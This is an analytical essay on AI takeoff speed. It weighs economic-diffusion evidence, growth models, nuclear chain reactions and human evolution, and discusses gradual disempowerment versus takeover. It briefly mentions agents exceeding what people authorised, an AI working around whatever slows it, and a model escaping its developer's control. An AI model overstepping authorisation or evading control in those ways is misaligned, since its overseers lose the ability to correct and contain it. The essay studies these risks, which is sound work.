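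Much of the alarming evidence from 2026 points towards the sudden kind of danger because it concerns agents that went beyond what people had authorised, but evidence for one kind of danger isn't evidence against the other. Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads is closer to the evidence needed to study gradual disempowerment, though it covers only one company, where people still supervise the work.

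Gradual disempowerment and an AI takeover don't exclude each other either. Gradual disempowerment matters most if takeoff is slow, because a takeoff lasting only weeks would leave no time for institutions to drift. But years of drift could also make a takeover easier, since AI that already ran power grids, banks and armies would have much less left to seize. Jedlička describes a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption slowly weaken society until it collapses.

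The dangers of a takeover and of a gradual loss of control overlap more than their remedies do. Making AI reliably obedient would greatly reduce the risk of a takeover, but it could speed up the gradual loss of control, because it would remove one of the main reasons companies and governments have for keeping people in charge of important decisions.

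## Will AI spread slowly like electricity or speed up growth like industry?

AI can push people out of the economy only as fast as companies adopt it, and economic history suggests two very different speeds. American factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors. The Industrial Revolution, by contrast, raised the growth rate of the whole economy, and by one extrapolation from it, the economy would eventually double every few weeks.

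### Invention, application and diffusion

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for a slow spread in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet. They consider AI important despite calling it "normal", and they expect it to change the economy over decades, with people staying in control of it.

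*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats the invention, application and diffusion of a technology as separate stages. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that runs on it (application) and the widespread use of that tool by law firms (diffusion). In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and later adaptation by society.

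A developer can release a better model within months, but its benchmark scores don't measure the work that follows. Somebody has to turn the model into a reliable product. A law firm that buys the product then has to decide who checks its output, who is liable for its mistakes, and what to charge for work that now takes ten minutes instead of a day.

Narayanan cites figures from Sam Altman as evidence that people's habits are the real bottleneck. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were choosing the more capable reasoning models on a given day before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. But GPT-5 switched to reasoning automatically, and within days Altman put the shares at 7% and 24%. Much of the delay had come from a menu that most people never opened, and changing the product quickly removed that delay.

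The authors have mostly kept their view since then, and they don't think a single product should change it. In a companion guide, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. In May 2026 they examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $900. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the code. But they accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

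That same month, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their essay and accepts its view of jobs but not its view of danger. Thompson notes that employment and wages are rising even for radiologists, whose jobs once seemed easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that they had never based their view of misuse on slow diffusion, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They would rather strengthen defences across society than restrict what AI companies can release. Not relying on slow diffusion makes their position more defensible, but it also means that the slow spread of electricity is no reason to worry less about AI attacks.

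### Why factories took forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half of it until about 1919. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Many early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but left the work unchanged. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put everything on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This often required a new building, so owners whose old buildings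 were still sound had good reason to wait. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith cites more recent research by Fiszbein and colleagues (2024) on electrification and Bartel (2005) on computer-controlled machines. He concludes from it that once a technology is useful enough to adopt, its local effect on productivity is very rapid and soon over. This is consistent with David's account. The country took forty years largely because factories switched at different times, so the national trend could be slow even if each factory changed quickly.

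A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and approval is much like a factory owner who switched to electric motors but kept the old drive shafts. The best reason to take the comparison seriously is that in both cases the gains are delayed until the work is reorganised. The main difference is that companies have less reason to wait with AI. They don't need new buildings to use it, a software update can bring a better model to every customer on the same day, and AI can do some of the reorganising. Electricity also contributed very little to research on improving electricity, so its history is no guide to a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI.

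### Hanson's growth modes

The case for a sudden speed-up draws on a much longer history. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled the size of the world economy over two million years. He treated history as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate, and fitted the data with two models. The simpler model adds the modes together as if they did not affect one another. The model he prefers allows a new mode to replace or complement the old one.

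| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | (no such mode) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, by extrapolation | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

In Hanson's preferred model, the economy doubled about 240 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 150 times as fast under industry as under farming. The hunting economy doubled about 160 times as fast as animal brains, whose growth Hanson uses as an earlier mode. If the next change is of similar size, the new doubling time would be industry's 6.3 years divided by one of these numbers, or about two weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expected the change to come within a century or so and to take less than five years.

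The three extrapolated figures agree closely, but they come from only three transitions, and in one of them brain size is used in place of economic output. Hanson's simple sum fits the data almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, yet it allows a next doubling time of up to four years. Hanson admits that the early data are also thin. He relied on genetic estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two numbers alone imply a doubling time of about 222,000 years, which is almost exactly his result for the whole hunting era.

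The model has also failed a modest test. It places the crossover from the old mode to industry in 2020, when its equations imply growth of roughly 5.5% a year and a doubling time of about 12 or 13 years. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reports that world output took about 19 years to double before the pandemic, from 2000 to 2019.

Other economists have read history differently. Open Philanthropy's own study found that growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, with no fixed modes. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, concludes that productivity rises by fixed amounts rather than fixed percentages, with larger steps beginning around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 every year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% once productivity reaches 200. Much the same history can therefore support a forecast of explosive growth or of a gradual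 slowdown, and we can't determine which is right by fitting curves to it. But growth of 2% or 3% a year is not a law of nature, because growth was far slower for most of history.

### How AI workers could raise growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, collects the main reasons to expect faster growth. For most of history, a larger economy could feed more people, and more people had more ideas about how to produce things. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Since then, companies have been able to invest in more machines, but they can hire more workers only by attracting them from somewhere else.

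If AI could do the work people do, businesses could buy more workers just as they buy more equipment. Suppose a worker's output is worth $100,000 a year, and a machine that produces the same amount costs $200,000. If the owners reinvest half of what the machines earn, each machine's earnings buy a quarter of another machine every year, so the number of machines grows by 25% a year and doubles about every three years. If research halves the price of a machine, growth rises to 50% a year, and if it halves the price again, to 100%. No economy could expand its human workforce that fast. Human workers may be no worse off at first.

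The example assumes that the millionth machine earns as much as the first, which would be true only if everything else the machines need also became plentiful. If they have to compete for land, electricity or approval from human inspectors, each one earns less and growth slows. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states more generally that growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

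Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether automation could make the economy grow about ten times as fast, a jump comparable to the Industrial Revolution. They examine nine objections and consider most unlikely to be decisive. They still think high confidence is unwarranted, mainly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI, how severe the physical bottlenecks would be, or how quickly AI could take over the remaining tasks. Their analysis covers AI that can replace people across most of the economy, which current systems can't do.

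### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics the following year, looked for signs of such a change in American data. He counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour and other ordinary inputs. Consumers may love their iPhones, he writes, but "they cannot eat the electronic output". If information can't easily replace ordinary inputs, even enormous improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to growth.

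He illustrates the other possibility with a simulation in which the workforce stays the same size, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Capital slowly takes over production, and because capital can produce more capital, growth accelerates, going off his chart after about 70 years. Wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, although workers receive almost none of total income. Wages rise because labour in the model never becomes entirely replaceable, so a fixed number of workers still receive a small share of an enormous economy.

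The date depends heavily on that elasticity. With the same formula, raising capital's share of income from 40% to 80% requires effective capital per worker to grow about 7,800-fold if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 36-fold if it is 2. Nordhaus found that the actual elasticity was close to 1, but he couldn't tell whether it was above or below 1.

Of his six tests on this side of the economy, two were positive, one was ambiguous and three were negative. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated three of the six, most recently in July 2026.

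| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Ambiguous | Left out: hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out: the ratio might eventually fall instead |
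| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Productivity surges outside the computer industry, hidden by poor measurement | Negative | Left out: hard to measure |

Nordhaus also found that, across 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, people mostly did not shift their spending towards the goods that technology was making cheaper. The categories whose prices fell fastest came to make up a slightly smaller share of spending, which reduced growth by about 0.1% a year.

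The 2021 version of his paper uses a somewhat different list of tests, including wage growth, which was slowing. In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of recent data. A more basic problem is that his dates come from extending slow trends in a straight line, although in the model he is testing, those trends eventually bend. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year only once capital receives about 80% of income.

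The Stanford tracker has twelve indicators, some of them new. As of July, two showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence". Output, total productivity and output per hour, which measure growth most directly, were all neutral. The indicator for real interest rates had moved from neutral in an earlier edition to mild. Real rates should rise if investors expect faster growth, but they also rise for other reasons.

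The label "strong" needs some care because the lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the 2010 level had persisted. Capital's share of income therefore counts as strong evidence partly because it kept rising, as it had for years before chatbots came into use. Nordhaus noted that computers and similar equipment were a shrinking part of the capital stock, but their share has since recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s.

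### Adoption and productivity in 2026

AI adoption looks much higher when measured by users than by hours. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that the share of Americans using generative AI rose from about 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later, though only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The share of working hours that involved it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, a rate of a little over two percentage points a year. Electric motors spread through American factories at almost the same pace between 1899 and 1919.

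That coincidence is weak evidence, because an hour in which somebody asks a chatbot one question counts the same as an hour in which an agent does all the work, and the figures are from before agents became common. Newer figures show companies moving faster. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings was unchanged at 37%.

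Programmers adopted AI early, and their experience looks much like that of the factories that kept their shafts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Writing code was only one step in turning an idea into a product people want.

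In February, Fortune (2026) reported that some economists think AI has begun to raise American productivity after years of investment. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter while employment in the industry fell, and inferred that "AI is making a large contribution to productivity growth". Such claims rest on the J-curve, in which companies look less productive while they put time and money into reorganising, and benefit later. The J-curve also describes electrification reasonably well. But in July the Stanford lab still found no break from the trend in productivity growth across the whole economy, so any gain from AI so far is small or limited to a few industries.

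Kurzweil's theory implied that productivity growth should speed up, but he admitted in 2024 that it has slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*.

So far, the economy looks much more like the early decades of electricity than the start of a new growth mode. This is weaker evidence for slow diffusion than it seems, because the explosive models also predict ordinary growth until machines can do most tasks. Sustained nationwide productivity growth above its 1950s peak would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion. Another decade of normal growth despite rapidly improving AI would be strong evidence against the explosive models.

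### Smith's case that steady progress matters as much

Smith argued in November 2026 that people spend too much time on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. He says even AI's sudden success in mathematics doesn't count as one, but he expects AI to surpass people in most fields fairly soon anyway if steady progress continues. He also doubts that slowing AI development would help with an explosion. At half the pace, an explosion due in 2032 would arrive in 2037, and AI safety research would still fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

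He is persuasive about the economy. He expects each application of AI to spread rapidly once it crosses a threshold of usefulness, producing "a whole bunch of little local Singularities". Whether these add up to a national one depends on their timing. Suppose the economy consists of 100 equally large tasks, and AI halves the cost of each task soon after the task crosses the threshold. If two tasks cross every year, costs across the economy fall by about 1% a year, similar to a good period of ordinary growth. If ten cross every year, costs fall by 5% a year, faster than any modern rich country has managed for long.

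Factories electrified one at a time, which spread the gains over decades. AI could bring gains to many professions at once, because lawyers, programmers and accountants can all use the same improved model. The gains would still come later in air traffic control, which tolerates fewer mistakes than marketing, and in the many jobs that need a capable robot as well as a capable model. Because AI could improve steadily while work changes unevenly, it is more useful to study when the changes arrive than how fast AI progresses on average.

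Smith is less persuasive about safety. If research became ten times as fast, as in Ord's example, laws and safeguards would fall much further behind than they do now. That makes any extra years before an explosion more valuable than Smith acknowledges.

### Does slow diffusion affect a loop inside the laboratories?

Kapoor and Narayanan think the same limits would apply even to AI that improves itself. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement would not be "an exception to these patterns". Narayanan is probably right about the effects on the wider economy, since hospitals, for example, would still have to change how they work.

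The loop in which AI helps build better AI doesn't depend on adoption by outside institutions such as hospitals. An AI company develops the model and the tools around it, and is the first to use them. Its staff are unusually willing to change how they work, and no outside regulator has to approve each new use. Anthropic describes its engineers as copying short snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then moving to agents that could write and edit whole files. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. This change in working methods took about three years and is on the scale of the one brought by the electric motor. A shortage of chips or experiments, rather than slow adoption, could hold the loop back inside a laboratory.

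Slow diffusion can still hold back the loop by reducing funding. AI companies buy chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect future revenue, and both depend on customers finding the products worth buying. If most companies continue to see no effect from AI on their earnings, investors may eventually stop funding ever larger data centres. Slow diffusion also gives developers less chance to learn from how customers use their models, particularly on messy tasks that are hard to turn into a test. These effects would take years to slow research down, so they matter if the loop needs years to build up, but hardly at all if it takes off within months.

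Slow adoption would delay the benefits of an intelligence explosion in a laboratory more than its dangers, because an attacker with a stolen copy of the model, or a model that escaped its developer's control, could do harm without anyone else adopting it.

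## Do nuclear weapons and human evolution show that sudden jumps happen?

Economic growth has been steady so far, but that doesn't rule out a sudden change. People who expect AI to advance suddenly often point to two precedents. A pile of uranium does very little until it reaches a certain size, and then its reaction grows by itself. Apes had little effect on the planet for millions of years, until one branch, humans, came to dominate it.

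The comparison here is between AI and the physics of nuclear weapons, whereas most of the scholars in Hatz's review compare AI with nuclear weapons to draw lessons for policy.

### Below one and above one

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other uranium atoms. The multiplier, which physicists call k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 fissions.

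| Steps | Fissions per step if k = 0.99 | Fissions per step if k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 366 | 2,705 |
| 300 | 49 | 19,788 |
| 500 | 7 | 144,773 |
| 700 | 1 | About 1.06 million |

The reactions are almost the same size after one step, but after 500 steps the second is about 22,000 times as large as the first. The first still produces about 100,000 fissions before it dies out, a hundred times as many as it started with. A reaction with a multiplier below 1 therefore amplifies the fissions that start it, but can't sustain itself.

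Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes how Enrico Fermi crossed the threshold in a squash court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi had calculated that his pile of graphite and uranium would reach a multiplier of 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction back, and the team pulled out the last rod a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron count climbed and then levelled off above zero, because uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously and the pile multiplied them. At 3.25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another foot and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes, because the multiplier had reached 1.0006. Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

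*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that the doubling took two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. The immediate neutrons alone gave a multiplier of 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late ones arrived. If the immediate neutrons had given 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 28 minutes of growth would have taken about a second and a half. The multiplier determines whether a reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each step takes. Ord makes the same point about generation times in AI.

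### What plays the part of the multiplier in AI

For AI, the multiplier is how much further improvement each improvement produces. The returns to research in the growth model and the strength of Wu's loops both measure this, which is why both have a threshold of 1. Human researchers correspond to the stray neutrons. While the multiplier is below 1, AI amplifies their contributions, but progress would fade if they stopped working. By Wu's rough calculation, AI research is still below the threshold.

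Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- **A fizzle, with a multiplier below 1.** Easy discoveries run out so quickly that millions of copies of a genius would achieve little more than one.
- **Combustion, with a multiplier slightly above 1.** AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, giving people some chance to react.
- **An explosion, with a multiplier far above 1 and short steps.** AI rewrites its own software or rents more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

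He expects the third. But a pile's multiplier stays nearly constant because fissions are much alike and a short run uses very little uranium. Discoveries differ more, and as the 2008 post acknowledges, you can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

Diminishing returns could therefore lower the multiplier as research goes on. Suppose it starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.001 with each step. The gain from each step grows for 100 steps, until it is about 130 times as large as the first. With a constant multiplier of 1.1, it would be almost 14,000 times as large by then. After those 100 steps, the AI keeps its earlier gains, but each new gain is smaller than the last. The multiplier could also rise for a while if somebody found an idea that, like calculus, makes many other problems easier.

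Yudkowsky also points out that an AI with a goal might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out.

Fermi's pile is good evidence that a system can change abruptly when a quantity passes 1, even though the previous step looked ordinary. It doesn't show how large the multiplier is in AI research, and Yudkowsky himself writes that "no argument by analogy is intended". One reader of the 2008 post noticed that the story is no more support for people who predict explosions than for people who doubt them. Fermi was right because he had a precise theory and had measured his pile as it grew. Nobody in the debate about AI has a theory that good, so measuring is probably the most useful part of Fermi's approach to copy.

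### How often technologies jump

The atomic bomb was also a jump in technology, but the chain reaction inside a bomb doesn't help design the next one, and people did all the research. To find out how common such jumps are, AI Impacts studied 38 trends in past technologies, such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the performance of chess programs.

To choose them, AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of graphs with abrupt steps. Its researchers followed no formal procedure and deliberately looked for jumps, because they wanted to learn what jumps look like rather than exactly how common they are.

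They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. For each new record, they extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and worked out how long the same gain would have taken at the old rate. Then they subtracted the time it had taken. If towers had been getting one metre taller each year, and the record then rose by 50 metres in two years, the jump would be 48 years. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years and "robust" if it clearly broke with an established trend, which was a matter of judgment.

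*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that passed both tests, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and a new kind of superconductor. Such jumps appeared in 32% of the trends. Another five events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years.

The nuclear jump was by far the best known and one of the largest. In an early post on the project, Grace (2015) noted that explosive power per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years and then more than eleven times at once. At the earlier rate of a little over 600 years per doubling, the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress, the figure given in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. Other ways of estimating the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

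Rough estimates show no sudden drop in the cost of explosive power when nuclear weapons arrived. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, counting only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb. An atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it was equivalent to, or about $111,000 including a share of the development cost. The new weapon's advantage was that it produced an enormous explosion and could be carried by one aeroplane.

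AI Impacts attributes the jump to atomic nuclei holding far more energy than chemical bonds, rather than to the chain reaction. Physicists had discovered fission only in 1938, and the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on using it. AI could jump similarly if researchers found a fundamentally better learning method. A sudden rise in spending is less likely to cause a jump, because AI companies already spend far more than $23 billion every year.

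Some of the other jumps were foreseeable. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner in 1909, but it could cover only a few hundred feet. Planes improved for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, and when one had the range, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump too.

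Whether something counts as a jump can also depend on which trend curve it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it roughly 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinity, a singularity, in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Shipbuilding never reached that singularity, and the *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship by many measures for about forty years.

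### What the base rate can tell us

The 32% is at best an upper limit on how often a technology jumps at some point in its history, since people suggested many of these cases because they already suspected a jump. It also covers long periods. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would mean a 1% chance in any ten years. But progress was much slower for most of that time, so this figure could easily be too low for a fast-moving field. The study included only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no substantial jump in either.

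Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also works poorly for AI, because the field moves so fast. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so even a ten-year jump would add 140 points at once, when the best score in September was 167. AI could surpass every human expert without a jump that AI Impacts would call large. Even six months of progress arriving overnight might be enough to catch a government unprepared.

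In the study, trends in product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, while trends in all other measures averaged 0.7. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, someone who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old pace.

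### From apes to people

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, which is recent by the standards of evolution. Human brains are now about four times as large, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how they work rather than from their size. Yet humans decide what happens to the forests where chimpanzees live. He takes this as evidence that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. His argument runs:

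1. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors by the same blind method throughout.
2. The improvements didn't take longer and longer to arrive. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step before it.
3. Cleverer ancestors couldn't redesign their own brains, so one improvement did nothing to speed up the next.
4. AI that does AI research can use each improvement to find the next.
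5. So once AI is good enough for its own contributions to matter, its progress should accelerate.

The second step is the weakest. Yudkowsky admits that a critic could accuse him of choosing fossils that suit his argument, and that we can't easily measure how much cleverer each species was than the last. He also defends the step by arguing that if each gain had been harder than the one before, slower species should have had time to catch up, just as many species have evolved poison and none is far ahead of the rest. But humans did have close rivals. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and made sophisticated tools, and they died out only about 40,000 years ago. The absence of rivals today may be better evidence of what happens to a close competitor than of how hard brains are to improve.

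In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky suggests that people "fell up the stairs". One improvement, perhaps in guessing what others were thinking, made the next one easier, and so on through language and politics, while natural selection continued at its usual pace. What he calls a cascade can produce a jump even if the process behind it doesn't speed up, but it is very hard to predict because each step differs from the one before.

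#### Hanson's reply

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on Hanson's blog in late 2008. Hanson thought the important change was that people could share what they learned and build on it. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago. Their brains changed little in that time, but their knowledge accumulated. An individual human is not very capable without that knowledge, and few of us could make even a good stone axe. If Hanson is right, AI's progress should come from many developers who learn from one another, rather than from a single system that suddenly surpasses all others.

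Quintin Pope made a similar reply in 2023 in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted leap in AI's general abilities. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, and only slow genetic changes carry over to the next generation. Humans began to pass on what they had learned as well, which let them improve far faster. AI models already learn from what earlier people wrote, so developers can't introduce this kind of learning for the first time, and AI mostly lacks the cause of the leap in human history.

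These replies explain the timing of human history much better than brain changes do. However, Yudkowsky has a good answer to the idea that sharing makes an AI explosion unlikely. He argues that people are bad at sharing, since each new scientist spends many years in school and nobody can copy a skill from one brain to another. His example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a huge team of players who voted on their moves over the internet, though Yudkowsky later gave it less weight after learning that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions. AI systems can copy a skill exactly, so if sharing made humans powerful, it might do even more for machines.

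So the disagreement is about how much AI has already benefited from culture. Language models have already learned from most of what people have written down. But an AI agent that learns something useful at work usually can't pass it on to other copies of the same model. If developers found a way for a million copies to pool everything they learned each day, that would be the closest thing in AI to the invention of culture, and a jump would be much more plausible.

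#### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a different explanation in 2018. Evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A chimpanzee's survival depends on food, rivals and mates, so there had been little selection for scientific ability in apes. A fairly small change could therefore improve that ability enormously. AI companies, however, are constantly trying to make their models more useful. If a small change would make a model far better at research, they have probably been looking for it, and they will tend to find such changes one by one as they become possible.

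This is a strong objection to treating the chimpanzee as a model of early AI, though its strength depends on whether engineers select for the abilities that matter. They select for what they can measure, and METR's assessment covered well-specified tasks because messy ones are hard to grade. If doing messy tasks well requires an ability that the usual tests barely measure, AI might still be in the chimpanzee's position with respect to that ability, and could improve at it suddenly. Ngo was disappointed that such an influential argument had received so little scrutiny.

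It is part of Christiano's broader case for a slow takeoff. He argues that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. That AI will be almost as useful, so the world will already be changing rapidly when the very powerful one arrives. He thinks this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the argument in 2021, they disagreed mainly about the period before very powerful AI exists.

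Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. He predicts that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, close to the 20% that Nordhaus counts as a singularity. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is also gradual and continuous but would be dangerous to ski down.

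### The record since 2023

AI's overall progress since 2023 has looked more gradual than sudden on Epoch's index, though results on individual tests have changed much more abruptly.

The American bar exam is an early case. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, put the model at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, released less than four months earlier, was at about the 10th. The score rose 40%, from 213 to 298 out of 400. Human scores bunch in the middle, so a moderate gain in points moved the model past most test-takers. The percentile also depends on the comparison group. Eric Martínez later calculated that GPT-4 would have been below the 69th percentile among people who took the exam in July, when fewer are retaking it after failing.

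Scores on Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, showed a more genuine jump. In each of its coloured-grid puzzles, the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. At the earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, going from 5% to 76% would have taken 57 years, so by AI Impacts' method this is a jump of about 56 years. It probably wouldn't count as robust, because the earlier trend has so few data points. OpenAI had also trained the model on some of the public puzzles, and an earlier reasoning model had reached about 18% that September.

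An index of AI ability can rise smoothly while scores on single tests jump, because a test only registers progress near its own level of difficulty. Suppose models get 10% of a test's questions right when they are five points below the test's difficulty on Epoch's index, and 90% when they are five points above. At 14 points a year, models cover those ten points in less than nine months. The score stays near zero for years, rises quickly and then stays near 100%, while the models' ability rises at the same rate throughout. The index combines many tests of different difficulty, so the score on one is usually starting to rise quickly as the score on another levels out. Aeroplanes also improved steadily for years before they suddenly broke the Atlantic record.

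But this can't fully explain the puzzles. Reasoning was a new method, and Epoch found that overall progress sped up around the time it arrived, much as Grace's observation about jumps and growth rates would predict.

A sudden jump in a single ability can harm people even when the average across abilities rises smoothly. If, within nine months, AI went from finding almost none of the serious flaws in a bank's software to finding most of them, the bank would have only those nine months to respond, however steady the index was. Banks would cope best if they had used easier versions of the task to track that ability while scores on the full task were still close to zero.

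Neither comparison has had a decisive test yet. The public index does not show the ever-rising pace that a multiplier above 1 would produce, and Anthropic's doubled pace is too recent to be conclusive. Slightly better models have arrived steadily, as Christiano's view of engineering would predict. This is evidence against the idea that some small change will suddenly turn a chimpanzee-like system into a human-like one.

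His prediction about the economy looks less accurate so far. He argued that AI slightly too weak to transform the world would already have a large effect on growth. Models now do original mathematics and write most of the code at a leading AI company, yet the world economy is growing far too slowly to double in four years. The effect may only be delayed, as it was with electric motors. But if AI research sped up tenfold inside the laboratories while most companies were still deciding how to use last year's models, progress could look continuous to the researchers and very sudden to everyone else.
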